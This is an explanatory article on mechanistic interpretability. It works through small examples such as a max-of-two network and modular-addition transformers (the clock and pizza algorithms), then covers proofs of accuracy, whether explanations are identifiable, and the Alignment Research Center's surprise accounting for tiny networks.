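# Mechanistic interpretability and the explanation of weights: what each claims to explain about a neural network

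## Weights, activations and four ways to explain a network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers. It may turn the brightness of an image's pixels into the name of an object, or a stretch of text, coded as numbers, into a probability for each word that could come next. Programmers write the general plan of the calculation, called the architecture, but an automatic process called training adjusts the numbers that determine what the calculation achieves. These numbers are called weights or parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. The people who build a network can therefore usually say how they trained it and how well it performs, but not how it arrives at an answer.

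Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer the computations a trained network performs. But "explaining a network" can mean answering several different questions, and a good answer to one is often mistaken for an answer to another.

### How a network computes, and how training sets its weights

A network consists of simple units called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results (often with a constant) and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The output is the neuron's activation, which the next layer takes as input.

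After training, a network's weights stay the same for every input, while its activations change with the input.

Consider a network that returns the larger of two numbers, x and y. It has one neuron, h, between input and output:

h = ReLU(x − y)

output = h + y

The network has four weights: +1 from x to h, −1 from y to h, +1 from h to the output, and +1 directly from y to the output. When x = 5 and y = 3, h is 2 and the output is 5. When x = 3 and y = 5, x − y is −2, so ReLU sets h to 0 and the output is again 5.

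The network could not compute the larger of two numbers x and y without ReLU. A weighted sum ax + by needs a = 1 to be right for 1 and 0, and b = 1 to be right for 0 and 1, but it then returns 2 for 1 and 1. Adding a constant does not help, because the constant would have to be 0 for the sum to be right for 0 and 0.

A person picked these four weights, but in most networks gradient descent finds them. It starts from random weights, runs the network on examples and scores the error with a single number, the loss. It then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it.

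Suppose three of the four weights are already right and the one from h to the output is 0.5. For the inputs 5 and 3, the output is 0.5 × 2 + 3 = 4, which is 1 too low, so the squared error is 1. Since h is 2, raising the weight raises the output twice as fast, and the squared error falls at a rate of 4 per unit of weight. Raising the weight by 0.05 times that rate, or 0.2, brings it to 0.7, the output to 4.4 and the squared error to 0.36. More steps bring the weight close to 1. Real training adjusts all the weights at once, over an enormous number of examples.

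### Four questions about one small network

Someone who asks for an explanation of this network might want to know any of the following:

- What do the activations represent?
- How do the weights compute the output?
- Which weights does a behaviour depend on?
- Why did training produce those weights?

**What the activations represent.** The activation h is the amount by which x exceeds y, or 0 if it does not. An observer could discover this without looking at the weights, by running many pairs of numbers through the network and recording h. But if every test pair had y = 3, "x minus 3, or 0 if that is negative" would fit the records equally well.

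Matching records is also too weak a test of representation in general, since an activation can track something that the network never uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three conditions from earlier work by Jacqueline Harding. The activation must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and an intervention must be able to make the network misrepresent the property. The neuron h meets all three conditions. It tracks the excess of x over y, and without it the network outputs 3 when x = 5 and y = 3. Forcing h to 2 when x = 3 and y = 5 makes the network output 7, which would be correct if x were 2 more than y.

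**How the weights compute the output.** The +1 and −1 weights into h compute x − y, ReLU sets the result to 0 if it is negative, and the two remaining weights add y back. If x is larger, the output is (x − y) + y = x. Otherwise it is 0 + y = y. This argument covers every pair of numbers, including those never tried, which no collection of recorded activations could do.

**Which weights the behaviour depends on.** The standard tool here is ablation: remove or neutralise a component and see what the network does without it. Setting each weight to zero in turn gives this:

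| Weight set to zero | Output for x = 5, y = 3 | Output for x = 3, y = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 5 |
| x into h | 3 | 5 |
| y into h | 8 | 8 |
| h to output | 3 | 5 |
| y to output | 2 | 0 |

Two of the weights matter for the pair 5 and 3 but make no difference for 3 and 5, so whether a weight seems to matter depends on which inputs the experimenter tries. For positive numbers, the network always returns y, whether the experimenter removes the weight from x into h or the one from h to the output. Ablation shows that the behaviour needs both weights, but not that one feeds a number into a subtraction and the other carries the result to the output.

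**Why training produced those weights.** The weights of a trained version of the network depend partly on the examples. Suppose that, from the point in training when the weight from h to the output was 0.5, y had been larger in every training pair. Then h would always have been 0 and the output always right, so gradient descent would have left the weight at 0.5, and the finished network would answer 4 for the pair 5 and 3. The weight reaches 1 only because x is larger in some of the examples.

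The weights also depend on where training started, because correct behaviour does not determine them uniquely. Doubling both weights into h and halving the weight out of it leaves the output unchanged. For example, x = 5 and y = 3 now give h = 4, and the output is still 4 × 0.5 + 3 = 5. Any positive factor works in place of 2, so infinitely many sets of weights give the same output on every input. For a network this small, it is possible to work out which set training reaches. Scaling up the weights into h by one per cent changes the output exactly as much as scaling up the weight out of it by one per cent. So if the training steps are very small, the sum of the squares of the weights into h, minus the square of the weight out of it, stays constant during training. A successful run that began with these weights near zero therefore ends with weights of roughly 0.84 and −0.84 into h and 1.19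 out of it.

A network's behaviour does not determine its method either. A mirrored network computes h = ReLU(y − x) and then h + x. It also returns 5 for x = 5 and y = 3, but h is 0 because it measures how far y exceeds x. An explanation written for the original network would correctly predict every output of the mirrored one but misdescribe its intermediate steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's own.

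### What mechanistic interpretability sets out to explain

The founding work in the field tried to explain the weights. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and made three claims that they called speculative. The first is that the basic unit of a network is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer (sometimes just one neuron). The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which carry out recognisable pieces of the computation. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks, though they had only anecdotal evidence for this.

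Their main example was a family of neurons that respond to curves, and separate parts of the evidence for it address two of the four questions. One part concerns what the activations represent. The images they generated to make such a neuron fire strongly contained curves, and so did the photographs that made it fire most. When they rotated a photograph, the response faded in one neuron and grew in the neuron for the next orientation.

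The researchers then examined the weights. An early curve neuron connects to a later one through a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. The positive weights trace out the curve when the two neurons have similar orientations, and the weights along the curve are negative when the orientations are opposite. The later neuron therefore fires when small pieces of curve have the right orientations and positions. To check their account, the researchers used it to set all the weights of a curve detector by hand. The copy behaved much like the original, which is good evidence that they had found the main mechanism. However, they did not understand the role of many smaller weights, and the grids they displayed merge two successive steps and ignore a ReLU between them.

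*Visualizing Weights* (2021), which appeared in the same series of articles, puts the aim more bluntly, calling the weights "the fundamental thing you want to understand". Behind that remark is a comparison with software. Programmers write source code, which a machine translates into a binary, a long string of instructions that people can hardly read. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, likens a network's weights to such a binary, its architecture to the processor that runs the binary, its activations to the contents of memory while the program runs, and a feature to a variable. The comparison breaks down in one place, because training goes straight from an objective to the weights, without any source code in between. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) describes the field's task as turning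 the weights into something like source code.

Much of the work describes activations even when the aim is to explain the weights. Olah's reason is that nobody can understand the instruction y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for, and nobody can understand a weight without knowing what the neurons it connects represent. The −1 in the small network means "subtract y" only to someone who knows that it runs from y to a neuron that measures a difference. Even then, that person couldn't tell from the four weights whether x and y are temperatures or auction bids. In his 2023 talk, Olah showed the weights between two neurons of InceptionV1, which look like an arbitrary grid until one learns that the earlier neuron responds to a dog's head facing right and the later one to a dog's head with a neck. The weights are positive on the side where the head belongs. When an audience member questioned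 the pictures he used to label neurons, Olah replied that they serve as variable names and that the weights are the code.

So describing activations came into the programme as a step towards reading the weights, which has proved much harder. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* restates the hope of reading a network like a program, and favours weights because they describe the direct effect of one unit on another in every context. The obstacle is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Olah and colleagues had already pointed out that if two neurons have five unrelated meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections.

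Some researchers respond by splitting the weights of an existing network into simpler parts, and others by changing how the network is trained. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains language models in which most weights are zero, and gives a complete diagram of a circuit that closes a quoted string. The paper acknowledges that such training is inefficient, and its attempt to link these models to ordinary ones is preliminary.

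More recent definitions focus on mechanisms and mention weights less. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) follows the survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee Sharkey and colleagues, 2025) in defining the field by its search for the mechanisms by which a model works. A mechanism here is a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces the thing to be explained. Williams and colleagues disagree with the survey's image of carving networks at their joints, which suggests that there is one correct way to divide a network. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one, and Williams and colleagues would judge a division of a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. They also point out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside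 the network, such as a direction, and for the property in the world that it represents, so a catalogue of features can be a list of either.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the strictest definition. An explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability if it meets four conditions:

- It is model-level: it concerns the network itself and leaves aside the product around it, with its tools and its method of picking words.
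- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network. They compare an explanation that fails here to saying that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed it.
- It is causal-mechanistic: it follows a continuous chain from cause to effect. A correlation does not qualify, and neither does a statement of purpose or an appeal to a general law.
- It is falsifiable. Olah and colleagues had proposed a test of this kind: anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when someone edits its weights.

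The subtraction account of the small network meets all four. It predicts, for instance, that deleting the −1 will change the answer for 5 and 3 to 8. A description of h alone gives one step of the process, and the ablation table gives causes without the steps between them. Why training produced the weights is largely a separate question. In a well-known attempt to answer it, Varma and colleagues proposed an account in 2023 of why training comes to favour one circuit over another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that this account is not ontic, because it relies on a hypothesised measure of efficiency.

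None of the four conditions requires an account of the weights themselves. The authors' measure of explanatory faithfulness compares the activations that the explanation predicts at each layer with those the network produces, over some chosen set of inputs. An explanation can therefore match the network on those inputs and fail on others. For example, the explanation "h is x − y", which omits the ReLU, matches the small network perfectly on pairs where x is larger but fails on any pair where y is larger.

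An explanation that uses the weights can also be a poor one. Every network has what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a straightforward explanation, a record of each calculation it performs on a given input. This record is a formal proof that the network gives a particular output for that input. It would take two lines for the small network and be quite helpful, but for a language model it would run to billions of multiplications and teach a reader almost nothing about how the model works.

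Whether an explanation concerns activations or weights depends mostly on the individual result, not on which camp the researchers belong to. Williams and colleagues use "mechanistic interpretability" to include earlier and parallel work on language and vision, but note that some people reserve the name for the community around *Zoom In* and its successors. The curve-detector study, from the centre of that community, contains both kinds of explanation in a single article. Some groups do start from the weights on principle, and they use different methods.

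An account of activations can also explain a network's behavior without an account of its weights. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook discuss CLIP, a network that matches images with text. CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, and Kästner and Crook argue that this knowledge made the mistake easy to explain and predict. The finding covered what the neurons respond to, but not how CLIP's weights make them respond that way.

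## A network that learned modular addition: an algorithm read from the weights

Modular addition is ordinary addition that starts again from 0 when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. A clock has a modulus of 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on this task and worked out how it gets its answers. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, combines layers of neurons with attention heads, which carry information from one position in the input to another in proportions that depend on the input. This one has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It takes an input of the form "a b =" and scores each of the 113 possible answers. The input represents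 numbers as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in it shows that 51 comes after 50. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the other pairs right as well.

### The algorithm

The network places the numbers on a circle. Its first set of weights, the embedding, turns the symbol a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of the point at angle wa. Here w = 2πk/113, and the frequency k is the number of times the numbers 0 to 112 wind round the circle. Adding numbers then means adding angles, and sums that differ by 113 land on the same point because their angles differ by k full turns.

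Two trigonometric identities add the angles using only sines and cosines:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Both require the network to multiply something that depends on a by something that depends on b. The attention heads and neurons do this approximately. A third identity then scores each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

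For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so this step is a weighted sum, which the output weights can compute. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then 0 or 113, which makes the angle w(a + b − c) zero or a whole number of turns.

For 100 + 50 with k = 14, the number 100 sits at 140.2 degrees and 50 at 70.1 degrees. The angles add up to 210.3 degrees, which is where 37 sits. But 45 sits at 207.1 degrees and scores 0.998, so a little noise could make the network choose it instead. The network avoids this by adding up the scores for five frequencies, since numbers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on another.

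| Candidate answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

If all five frequencies count equally, no wrong answer scores higher than 53 does here. The real network gives them somewhat unequal weight.

### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

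The weights give direct evidence for the first and last steps. Nanda and colleagues analysed the embedding with a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six had a noticeable size, and the later parts of the network use five of those. The weights from the neurons to the scores form a 113 by 512 grid. Ten patterns, the cosine and sine that appear in the third identity for each of the five frequencies, reproduce that grid with an error of less than 0.55 per cent of its size.

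The evidence for the middle step, the multiplication, comes mostly from activations. The researchers combined the neurons' activations in the proportions that the output weights use, and got something very close to cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). These formulas explain 93 to 98 per cent of the variation across inputs, depending on the frequency. For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, a short formula in sines and cosines of one frequency explains over 85 per cent of the variation.

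The ablations then tested whether the network depends on these patterns. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse. When the researchers removed the ten patterns from the neurons' output, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random. Keeping only the five frequencies in the scores cut the loss by 70 per cent. This is strong evidence that the algorithm produces the right answers. It also means that the network does something else, slightly harmful, that the account leaves out.

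Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies differed from network to network.

Knowing the algorithm also let the researchers watch it form. The network had memorised its training pairs by about the 1,400th pass through the data, but it kept failing on other pairs until around the 10,000th, when it improved abruptly, a delayed jump called grokking. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the scores at each stage to measure how much the network relied on them, and found that this reliance grew steadily long before the jump. The jump came as weight decay, a part of training that shrinks weights, removed the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still treats grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely tracked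 a mechanism through training.

None of this explains why training produces sines and cosines. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not produce them just because a network can use them. For two-layer networks, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proposes that frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and that the winner depends on each frequency's initial strength and how well its phases were aligned.

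### A second algorithm for the same task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that not every network good at modular addition works this way. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed so that both inputs always count equally. Both kinds placed the numbers on circles and reached perfect accuracy. The networks with ordinary attention used the algorithm above, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock, while those with fixed attention used a different one, called the pizza.

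The pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint between 1 and 5. The midpoint between 8 and 10 lies in the direction of 9, on the opposite side of the same line through the centre. All these pairs add up to 6 on the clock, and every other total has its own line. The network can therefore find the total by averaging the two points and identifying which line the result falls on. This requires absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, whereas the clock algorithm requires multiplication.

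Opposite numbers are the weak spot. The midpoint between 12 and 6 is the centre of the clock face, and so is the midpoint between 1 and 7, although the totals differ. This weakness leaves a trace in the scores, which for each frequency have the form

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor depends on how far apart the inputs are. It does not appear in the clock's scores.

Zhong and colleagues used that factor to tell the two algorithms apart. They reduced the embedding of a fixed-attention network to one circle at a time, and the pizza formula then explained 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, while the clock formula explained 75 per cent. They also compared the effects of nudging the embeddings of a and b. The two effects were 99 per cent similar in the fixed-attention network but only 33 per cent similar in the ordinary one, as the two algorithms predict.

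When the researchers blended fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions, the networks switched fairly sharply from one algorithm to the other. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the clock algorithm. Other algorithms are also possible. Only about a third of the one-layer networks in these experiments had circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of those unexplained.

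How much the clock and pizza algorithms differ depends on how abstractly they are described. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as versions of one abstract procedure, which splits the problem into a few coarser ones and finds the answer that fits them all. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) suggests that the networks all compute the same geometric map, from a pair of angles to their sum, through different intermediate steps. Under either description the intermediate steps still differ, so anyone predicting the effect of editing a weight still has to know which algorithm the network uses.

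Finding waves in the weights does not show whether a network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), five frequencies accounted for 98.5 per cent of the embedding's strength in a transformer and about 75 per cent in networks without attention. Clock and pizza networks would both show this kind of concentration in a few frequencies.

### What the neurons do

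Nanda and colleagues had found which waves go into the layer of neurons and which come out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Zhong and colleagues had checked that layer by running every input through it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained how the layer works in pizza networks.

Their explanation is that the neurons jointly estimate the area under a curve. The textbook way to estimate such an area is to add up many thin rectangles, and each neuron supplies one. A neuron's input weights correspond to some offset φ round the circle, and its output weights to an offset of almost exactly 2φ. The offsets of the different neurons are spread fairly evenly. Adding up all the neurons therefore approximates an integral with a known value:

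∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs over one full turn, from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score the network needs, apart from the factor that depends on a − b.

Yip and colleagues tested this explanation by using it to calculate an upper bound on the layer's error from the weights, without trying every input. In their main network, the bound was between 48 and 70 per cent, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3 to 5 per cent. The bound is loose, but any bound under 100 per cent requires some knowledge of the layer. They then examined 151 networks trained from different starting weights. In 100 of them, each neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights, as the explanation requires, and in 54 of those 100 the offsets were also roughly evenly spread. The explanation evidently fits many networks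 of this kind, but some only loosely.

Comparing the two formulas with the main network's full scores alone would have suggested the wrong algorithm. The clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variation in those scores and the pizza formula 86 per cent, although the network uses the pizza algorithm. Yip and colleagues used the weights to trace the clock formula's better fit to a weaker wave in each neuron, at twice the main frequency, which boosts the right answer where the pizza algorithm is weak.

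This work covered networks with fixed attention, so its results do not directly apply to the original network with modulus 113. The explanation of that network's neurons still consists mainly of formulas that match their activations.

### From an understanding of weights to a proof

If researchers understand a network's weights, they should be able to prove something about its behaviour without running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on a simpler task, returning the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no neurons. The models averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy.

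The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, so the largest dominates, and the head copies what it attends to into the output. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this account to varying degrees, each proving a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Wherever a strategy simplifies the network, it uses the worst case for the part left out, so the bound can be too low but never too high.

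| Proof strategy | Approximate number of calculations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million sequences | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat sufficiently small numbers alike | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second strategy relies on the fact that if one of these networks is right on certain simpler sequences made from the same numbers, it must also be right on the full sequence. The third uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, so the proof can replace all the numbers well below the largest with the worst-case number. This strategy also needs a less wasteful way to add up worst cases, without which the proved accuracy drops to 35 per cent.

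The proofs also test the explanation. Some proof strategies assume that a single pattern governs attention, and these yielded higher proven accuracies for networks where the assumption was closer to true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), recommend the method for grading any mechanistic explanation because it favors explanations that are both accurate and simple.

The main obstacle is noise. A network's weights contain many small irregularities that cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for them all adding up. When Gross and colleagues simplified three successive sets of weights separately, the worst-case error grew so large that the proof guaranteed nothing. They also found no computationally efficient way to verify the copying step. They suggest settling for typical errors instead of worst cases. This is close to mechanistic estimates, which predict a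 network's performance from its weights without guaranteeing it.

### Whether the evidence singles out one explanation

More than one explanation can pass every test so far. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, using networks small enough to list every candidate explanation.

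Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network had two layers of three neurons, and the researchers looked for explanations in two ways.

They first looked for circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. For each circuit, they listed the ways to assign every neuron a logical step consistent with its activations. Each circuit had 536 such assignments on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

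The second search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could be carrying out their steps. It tested these neurons with interchange interventions, which replace some of the network's activations on one input with those from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The search found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

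As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest candidate still left more than one. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, up to four tasks.

These counts include circuits that differ by only one connection, so a high count does not necessarily mean that the explanations disagree about anything important. Evidence from language models is mixed on whether they do. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found many different circuits for the same behaviour in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, but they were interchangeable in function, while the circuits found in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and rarer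 when it is high.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues broadened the criticism. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent signs of social emotion using the standard analysis. The equivalent test in interpretability applies a method to a network with random weights, which cannot contain the mechanism the method is meant to find, and many popular methods still return plausible explanations.

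One of the paper's experiments used probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model, distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The paper recommends that researchers make such comparisons routinely and, when the evidence fits several explanations, report all of them.

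*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained on modular addition with many wrong answers in their training data. Their accuracy was 0.40 per cent. The researchers took the phases of the waves in these networks' weights and built idealised networks from them, which reached 95.8 per cent. They conclude that the right algorithm is present before a network can answer correctly. The result shows that the weights contain suitable phases, but not whether the trained networks were using them, and the idealisation may have supplied part of the algorithm.

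Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue instead that every network has one underlying explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies, without rejecting this view, that anyone who believes in a single true algorithm needs evidence that identifies it.

Causal tests can supply some of that evidence. Ablation is a weak test when a network has spare routes to the same answer, since any one of them may suffice. Interchange interventions are more specific tests, so they rule out more candidate explanations. Adding other kinds of intervention can never increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly, and will often reduce it. But nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the remaining candidates, and 159 matches for the XOR network survived all of the interchange tests.

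The clock and pizza networks both answered every sum correctly and had circular embeddings, but an intervention distinguished them. When Zhong and colleagues reduced each embedding to a single circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for inputs at certain distances from each other, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on distance.

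## Networks with 10 to 432 weights: what a complete explanation would require

Nanda and colleagues found the main algorithm in their modular addition network, but their account left out part of what the network does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety, wants explanations that leave out nothing important, and has found them hard to produce even for networks with a few hundred weights.

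The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. The Center has spent the most time on a family of networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. It thinks it more or less understands the one with 32 weights, but it has failed to understand the one with 432.

### Explaining a network by estimating its accuracy

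Training selects weights that make a network good at its task, so the Center wants an explanation to show, from the weights, how well the network performs. It calls the resulting performance figure a mechanistic estimate.

A network's accuracy is usually estimated by sampling, which means running it on random inputs and counting the right answers. This assumes that the untested inputs would turn out like the tested ones, an assumption that a mechanistic estimate is not allowed to make. The Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a network for which a rough analysis of its structure suggested an average output of 0, but which then outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs tested. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator can count those hundred outputs, but it has to keep using an average of 0 for all the other inputs until it finds a reason in the network's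 structure to change that. The Center admits that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

A mechanistic estimate can be very poor. If a network has to choose between ten positions, "10 per cent" is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, made without looking at any weights. The Center judges estimates in two ways.

One way to judge a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy is to compare its error with the amount of computing it takes, using sampling as the benchmark. For a network that is right 95.3 per cent of the time, a sample of 1,000 lists typically gives an estimate within about 0.7 percentage points, and halving that error takes four times as many lists. A good mechanistic estimate should have an average squared error no larger than sampling's for the same amount of computing.

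The other is surprise accounting, which the Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) sets out in a formula:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Surprise is measured in bits, and one bit is the surprise of correctly calling one coin toss. The Center gives the example of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. To someone who knows nothing about the circuit, each output is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

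Suppose this person notices that the last gate is an OR. This adds 1 bit to the total, because the gate could have been an AND. But an OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four inputs, so each TRUE is now less surprising, and the total falls to about 107 bits. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other half, so one of the two inputs to the last gate is always TRUE. Establishing this takes another 22 yes-or-no observations about the gates, which leaves nothing to explain and brings the total to 23 bits.

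The Center considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the weights. For example, if only one in 2⁴⁰ random choices of weights would do as well as the trained ones, training supplied 40 bits. A higher total suggests that something left as coincidence in the explanation has a reason.

### The network with ten weights

The smallest network the Center describes in detail takes a list of two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. The network is recurrent, meaning it reads the list one number at a time and uses the same weights at each step. Its two neurons, here called u and v, start at 0 and carry information from one step to the next.

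By studying the trained network, the Center found a tidier set of weights that does the task perfectly. When this hand-built network reads a number x, it updates both neurons:

new u = ReLU(−u + v + x)

new v = ReLU(u − v − x)

After the last number, it scores the two positions, which the Center counts from 0:

score for position 0 = u − v

score for position 1 = −u + v

That makes ten weights, all +1 or −1: two for the input, four between the neurons and four for the scores. For the list (3, 5), the calculation goes like this:

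| Step | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After reading 3 | 3 | 0 |
| After reading 5 | 2 | 0 |

The scores are 2 and −2, so the network picks position 0, which holds the 3. For (5, 3), the neurons go from (5, 0) to (0, 2) and the scores are −2 and 2, so the network correctly picks position 1.

This works for every pair. After the first number, x₀, the difference u − v equals x₀, whether x₀ is positive or negative. After the second number, x₁, u is therefore ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and v is ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The score for position 0 is then x₁ − x₀, which is positive exactly when the first number is smaller.

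The trained network makes a mistake about once in 13,000 pairs. Its weights have the same signs as those in the hand-built network but less convenient sizes. The Center first rescales the neurons so that the two input weights are +1 and −1, which doesn't change any output. The weight from each neuron to itself then lies between −1 and 0, and the weight from each neuron to the other is at least 1.

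If the two numbers are far enough apart for their size, only one neuron is active at the end, and these ranges guarantee the right answer. If the numbers are close together, both neurons are active and push the scores in opposite directions. The score for position 1 then exceeds the score for position 0 by

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on several weights. A perfect network would need them to be equal. Training made them equal to within about 1 part in 2,048.

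The remaining mismatch causes the mistakes. If a₀ is larger than a₁ by 1 part in 2,048, the network gets the pair (1.0000, 1.0003) wrong, because the slightly larger coefficient outweighs the slightly larger number. On a graph with x₀ along one axis and x₁ along the other, the mistakes fill two thin wedges beside the diagonal. Together the wedges span an angle of 1/2,048 of a radian, and a full circle is 2π radians. The Center draws its test numbers from a standard bell curve, which spreads the pairs evenly in all directions, so the error rate is

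1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000

This is very close to the rate the Center measured. The deduction takes a few calculations, whereas sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

The surprise comes to about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size.
- 4 bits for which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of the four cases where only one neuron is active.
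- 22 bits for finding a₀ and a₁ equal to within 1 part in 2¹¹ in both cases where two neurons are active, at 11 bits each.

The count is rough. When only one neuron is active, the ratio of a₀ to a₁ is the size of one of the weights between neurons, so the four comparisons repeat checks already included in the 14 bits. The Center also did not measure how many bits of optimisation training supplied. It argues that 40 bits is plausible because training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal, and on that basis it is fairly comfortable claiming a full understanding.

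### From 32 weights to 432

The proof for the ten-weight network covers every combination of active and inactive neurons. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps, so for longer lists such a proof would soon take more computation than sampling. It would also contain more bits of surprise than the weights do.

| Weights | Neurons | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Accuracy of the hand-built version |
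|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 99.99% | 100% |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% |

For the 32-weight network, the Center used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, so that one calculation could stand in for several similar ones. The resulting estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling. The Center thinks it more or less fully understands this network too, but is less sure.

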